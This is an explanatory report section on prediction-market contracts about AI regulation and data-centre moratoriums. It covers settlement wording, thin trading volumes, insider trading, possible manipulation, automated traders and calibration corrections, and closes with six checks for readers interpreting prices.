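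A different problem arose in New York, where the legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium in June (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July the state halted large projects for up to a year (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*), but Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the halt by executive order (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). An executive order is not a bill, so on a strict reading this contract would not pay out on the country's first statewide moratorium.

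### How much money is behind the prices

The table compares AI contracts with election contracts. The AI figures come from Coinbase's listing of the Kalshi contract, Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and Polymarket's page. The Minnesota figure comes from News From The States' *Election betting is booming as the midterms near* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from Crane and Strumpf.

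| Contract | Exchange | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation becomes law by 2027 | Kalshi | $84,000 by June 2026 |
| US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | $96,000 by June 2026 |
| AI data-centre moratorium before 2027 | Polymarket | $50,000 by mid-May 2026 |
| Average of 24 House districts, 2024 | Kalshi | $10,000 in the last month |
| Average of 19 Senate races, 2024 | Kalshi | $530,000 in the last month |
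| Minnesota Senate race, 2026 | Kalshi | $1.8 million by 9 October |
| President, 2024 | Kalshi | $168 million in the last month |

These figures are only roughly comparable, and trackers show different amounts even for a single contract. ClearMarket showed $7,100 a few days before Coinbase showed $84,000. Even the larger figure is tiny for Kalshi, whose customers traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*), or $84,000 about every five seconds.

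Coinbase's page showed only $8 of trading in the AI-law contract over 24 hours. With so little trading, a reader may not be able to trade at the price shown. ClearMarket listed the contract at 17 cents, while Coinbase showed a $400 payout for $100, or 25 cents per dollar of payout. Coinbase describes its displayed prices as illustrative, so the gap may not be real. Only the current offers would show which price was available.

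### Would partisan money distort these prices?

The argument about partisan betting starts with people who bet for their own side, but on AI the sides do not neatly match the parties. Almost all Democratic legislators in Maine supported the state's moratorium, but a Democratic governor vetoed it. When the federal ban on state AI laws failed in 2025, a commenter on Manifold was relieved, but noted that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's reasons had not included existential risk. The commenter seems to have been loyal to a view about AI's dangers rather than to a party. These are only two episodes, and opinion could divide more by party once AI bills come to a vote.

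The second premise is that most of the money comes from one side. The people betting on AI laws are probably unrepresentative, since Polymarket's offshore exchange runs on cryptocurrency and those who follow AI policy closely include company staff. But some of them have a reason to bet that regulation will pass even if they oppose it. Suppose an AI company's employee owns $500,000 of its shares, which would fall by 10% if Congress passed a strict law. She could insure against the loss by buying 50,000 Yes contracts at 30 cents each. Her $15,000 purchase would raise the price of Yes, although she opposes the law.

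One such purchase could matter a great deal, because traders had only about $29,000 at stake in Kalshi's contract in June. Kalshi's limit of $25,000 per member would not prevent it. To test for bias and identify its direction, a researcher would need trading records linked to traders' employers, shareholdings or views on AI.

The third premise, that profit-seeking traders do not fully correct the price, is plausible here. Suppose the contract was worth 10 cents in June, when it cost 17. A trader who staked the full $25,000 on No at 83 cents would expect to earn about $2,100 before fees. But a bet that size would probably have moved the price and reduced her profit, and few professionals would study AI bills to earn a few hundred dollars.

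AI contracts may therefore be badly priced, but not because the subject's prominence has attracted a crowd of partisan traders. According to Struct, only 597 people had traded Polymarket's AI safety contract by June, and only 260 had traded its data-centre contract.

### Wording

Traders can forecast politics correctly and still lose money because of a contract's terms. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation did not pay out because, according to Robinhood's page, the act covers publishing such images and does not regulate language models themselves. A law against using language models to create the images would have counted.

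Kalshi's contract covers bills that have become law, but its terms also include an odd clause under which "an introduced bill" that extended existing export bans to AI software "would qualify". Read literally, that clause could make the contract pay as soon as a member of Congress introduced such a bill.

A law that only stopped states from regulating AI would match none of the restrictions in Kalshi's terms, even if it were the year's most important AI law. It would count in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, as would a law that pre-empted only some kinds of state AI rules. A federal AI law that overrode conflicting state laws only by implication would not count on Manifold. In November 2025, Manifold clarified that an executive order would not count either. Three weeks later, the White House issued an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws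 in court but could not itself repeal them, according to State of AI.

Small differences in contract terms also make prices hard to compare across exchanges. Polymarket's AI safety contract pays if a new law requires human oversight of AI systems. Kalshi's doesn't cover that requirement, but it does cover certain restrictions on foreign trade that Polymarket's leaves out. Either contract could reasonably cost more than the other.

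### Traders with inside knowledge

Company staff may know when a product will launch, and some appear to have bet on what they knew. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The engineer's bets were on search trends, not AI, according to Fortune (2026).

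The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It looked for signs such as new accounts and large bets, which would also flag some enthusiasts acting on a rumour. It is more suspicious that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. That is more than the combined volume of the three AI-policy contracts in the table.

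Insiders can make a price more accurate just before an announcement, but they also drive other traders away. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of releasing a model this month, and a correct bet pays $1. One trader in five works there and knows the answer, and the others buy Yes or No at random. If the release is coming, 60% of traders will buy Yes (all the insiders and half of the rest), compared with 40% if it is not. A Yes buyer is right 60% of the time, so a market maker who sells Yes for less than 60 cents will lose money on average, and the same applies to No. Ordinary traders must then pay 60 cents for a bet worth 50 cents to them, so many will leave. Insiders become a larger share of those who remain, which forces the market maker to raise both prices further.

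For AI laws, the people with inside knowledge work in government. According to Coinbase's page, anyone with material non-public information is barred from trading the AI-law contract. According to *Coming to an election near you* (Motta and Ralston, 2026), the Senate has banned senators and their staff from prediction markets, but members of the House and executive-branch employees could still use them as of June 2026.

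### Firms with a stake in the odds

Motta and Ralston also describe candidates who bet on their own campaigns. They warn that a higher price could bring a candidate better news coverage, which could influence voters. A company that wanted an AI bill to look doomed could bet against it in the same way, and this would cost far less than the nearly $7 million that one trader lost on Mitt Romney in 2012. On 24 April, the orders waiting in Polymarket's data-centre market were worth about $6,600, according to Orrery. Anyone willing to spend that much could have bought every Yes contract on offer, or every No contract.

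If journalists reported the new price as a change in the bill's prospects, legislators might read the coverage too. Profit-seeking traders could push the price back, but only if they noticed it, and the $25,000 bet suggests that few would be watching.

### Do automated traders help?

Software already corrects simple pricing errors, as it did on Intrade in 2012. A wrong price in a market on an AI law is harder for a program to exploit, because correcting it requires judging what Congress will do and ties up money until the deadline.

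AI models could still help by making research cheaper. A trader who spends $1,000 on No contracts at 83 cents each, when they are worth 90 cents, expects to earn about $84. That is too little to justify a day spent reading bills, but far more than the few dollars it would cost to have a model read them. If this is right, automated traders should improve the accuracy of prices most on obscure contracts.

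The AI contracts showed little sign of this by June 2026. Capable models were already widely available, yet people traded only $8 worth of Kalshi's AI-law contract in a day. The orders waiting in Polymarket's data-centre market did grow, from about $3,800 in March to $26,300 in June. Automated market makers may have posted some of them, but market makers can earn the spread even when the price is wrong.

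Other programs amplify errors. PolyPulse's page on the data-centre contract advertised a bot that copies the trades of "smart money" accounts. Copying puts more money behind the first buyer's opinion, whether or not it is correct. Traders who all consult the same AI model could have a similar effect, because many accounts would repeat its mistakes.

### What does a 30-cent price mean?

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if Congress passes a hypothetical Model Testing Act within two years. Political prices have tended to be too close to 50%, so a reader might apply Le's correction. With a slope of 1.83, the correction turns the 30-cent price into a 17.5% chance.

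However, that slope comes from Kalshi trades made between two days and one month before a contract closed. The table uses other slopes Le estimated for political contracts.

| Trades used to estimate the slope | Slope | Chance implied by 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, two days to one month before closing | 1.83 | 17.5% |
| Kalshi, over one month | 1.73 | 19% |
| Polymarket, over one month | 1.08 | 29% |
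| Kalshi, trades of a single contract | 1.19 | 27% |
| Kalshi, Trump administration (lowest and highest) | 0.54 and 1.64 | 39% and 20% |
| Kalshi, governors' races (highest) | 4.02 | 3% |

The results range from 3% to 39%, and none of the slopes comes specifically from contracts on AI laws. The "over one month" group combines six-week contracts with two-year ones. Le also found that the statistical model predicted slopes poorly for subjects left out of the data used to fit it, so applying the slopes to a new kind of question is risky.

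The table also leaves out the formula's intercept, which corrects for a general tilt toward Yes or No. For example, traders may overestimate how often bills become law. With a hypothetical intercept of −0.5, a 30-cent price would mean a 21% chance even with a slope of 1.

Adjusting a price for the cost of waiting gives a range of probabilities, not a single figure. If traders require 10% a year and the exchange pays no interest, a 30-cent price can persist at any true probability between 15% and 36%. If the exchange pays 4% interest, the range is 21% to 34%. Waiting alone could therefore explain the whole drop from 30% to 17.5%, but it could equally make the price too low.

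Applying both corrections would count some of the same error twice, because the long-dated trades in Le's data also tied up money. A reader who cut 30% to 15% to account for the wait, then applied the slope of 1.73, would end up at 5%. Without better evidence about this contract, it is more sensible to read 30 cents as a 15% to 35% chance.

The wording of a market's question could matter more than either correction. Suppose Congress has a 45% chance of requiring companies to test their models, but a third of that chance is that it does so through a defence bill instead of the Model Testing Act. A price of 30 cents is then right for a market on the Model Testing Act, but 15 points too low as a forecast of mandatory testing, which is what most readers want to know.

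### Six checks for a reader

The order matters, because a price that fails an early check may not be worth the later ones.

1. Read the settlement terms. Look for an event that would count but shouldn't, and one that should count but wouldn't. For Polymarket's data-centre contract, these might be a town ordinance and New York's executive order.
2. Look at recent trades and current offers as well as total volume, and work out how much money it would take to move the price by five cents. If a few hundred dollars would do it, the price may be one person's opinion.
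3. Compare the price with those on other exchanges, after checking that the terms match. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since traders on one exchange may be copying another.
4. Check how long traders must wait for payment, and work out the range of probabilities that the wait allows. When comparing today's price with an older one, allow for the days that have passed.
5. Find out who holds the large positions, if possible. Polymarket's records show accounts but not their owners' names, and Le's Kalshi data do not identify traders at all. A large bet from a new account shortly before a product launch may reflect inside knowledge. A single account holding most of the Yes contracts on a law may belong to someone insuring a business.
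6. Compare the price with forecasts from people who staked no money, such as Metaculus users or a panel of experts. Le notes that a fair comparison needs the same question and the same time horizon. AI experts may have their own hopes and financial interests, but when a contract has only a few hundred traders, a good panel deserves at least as much weight as the price.
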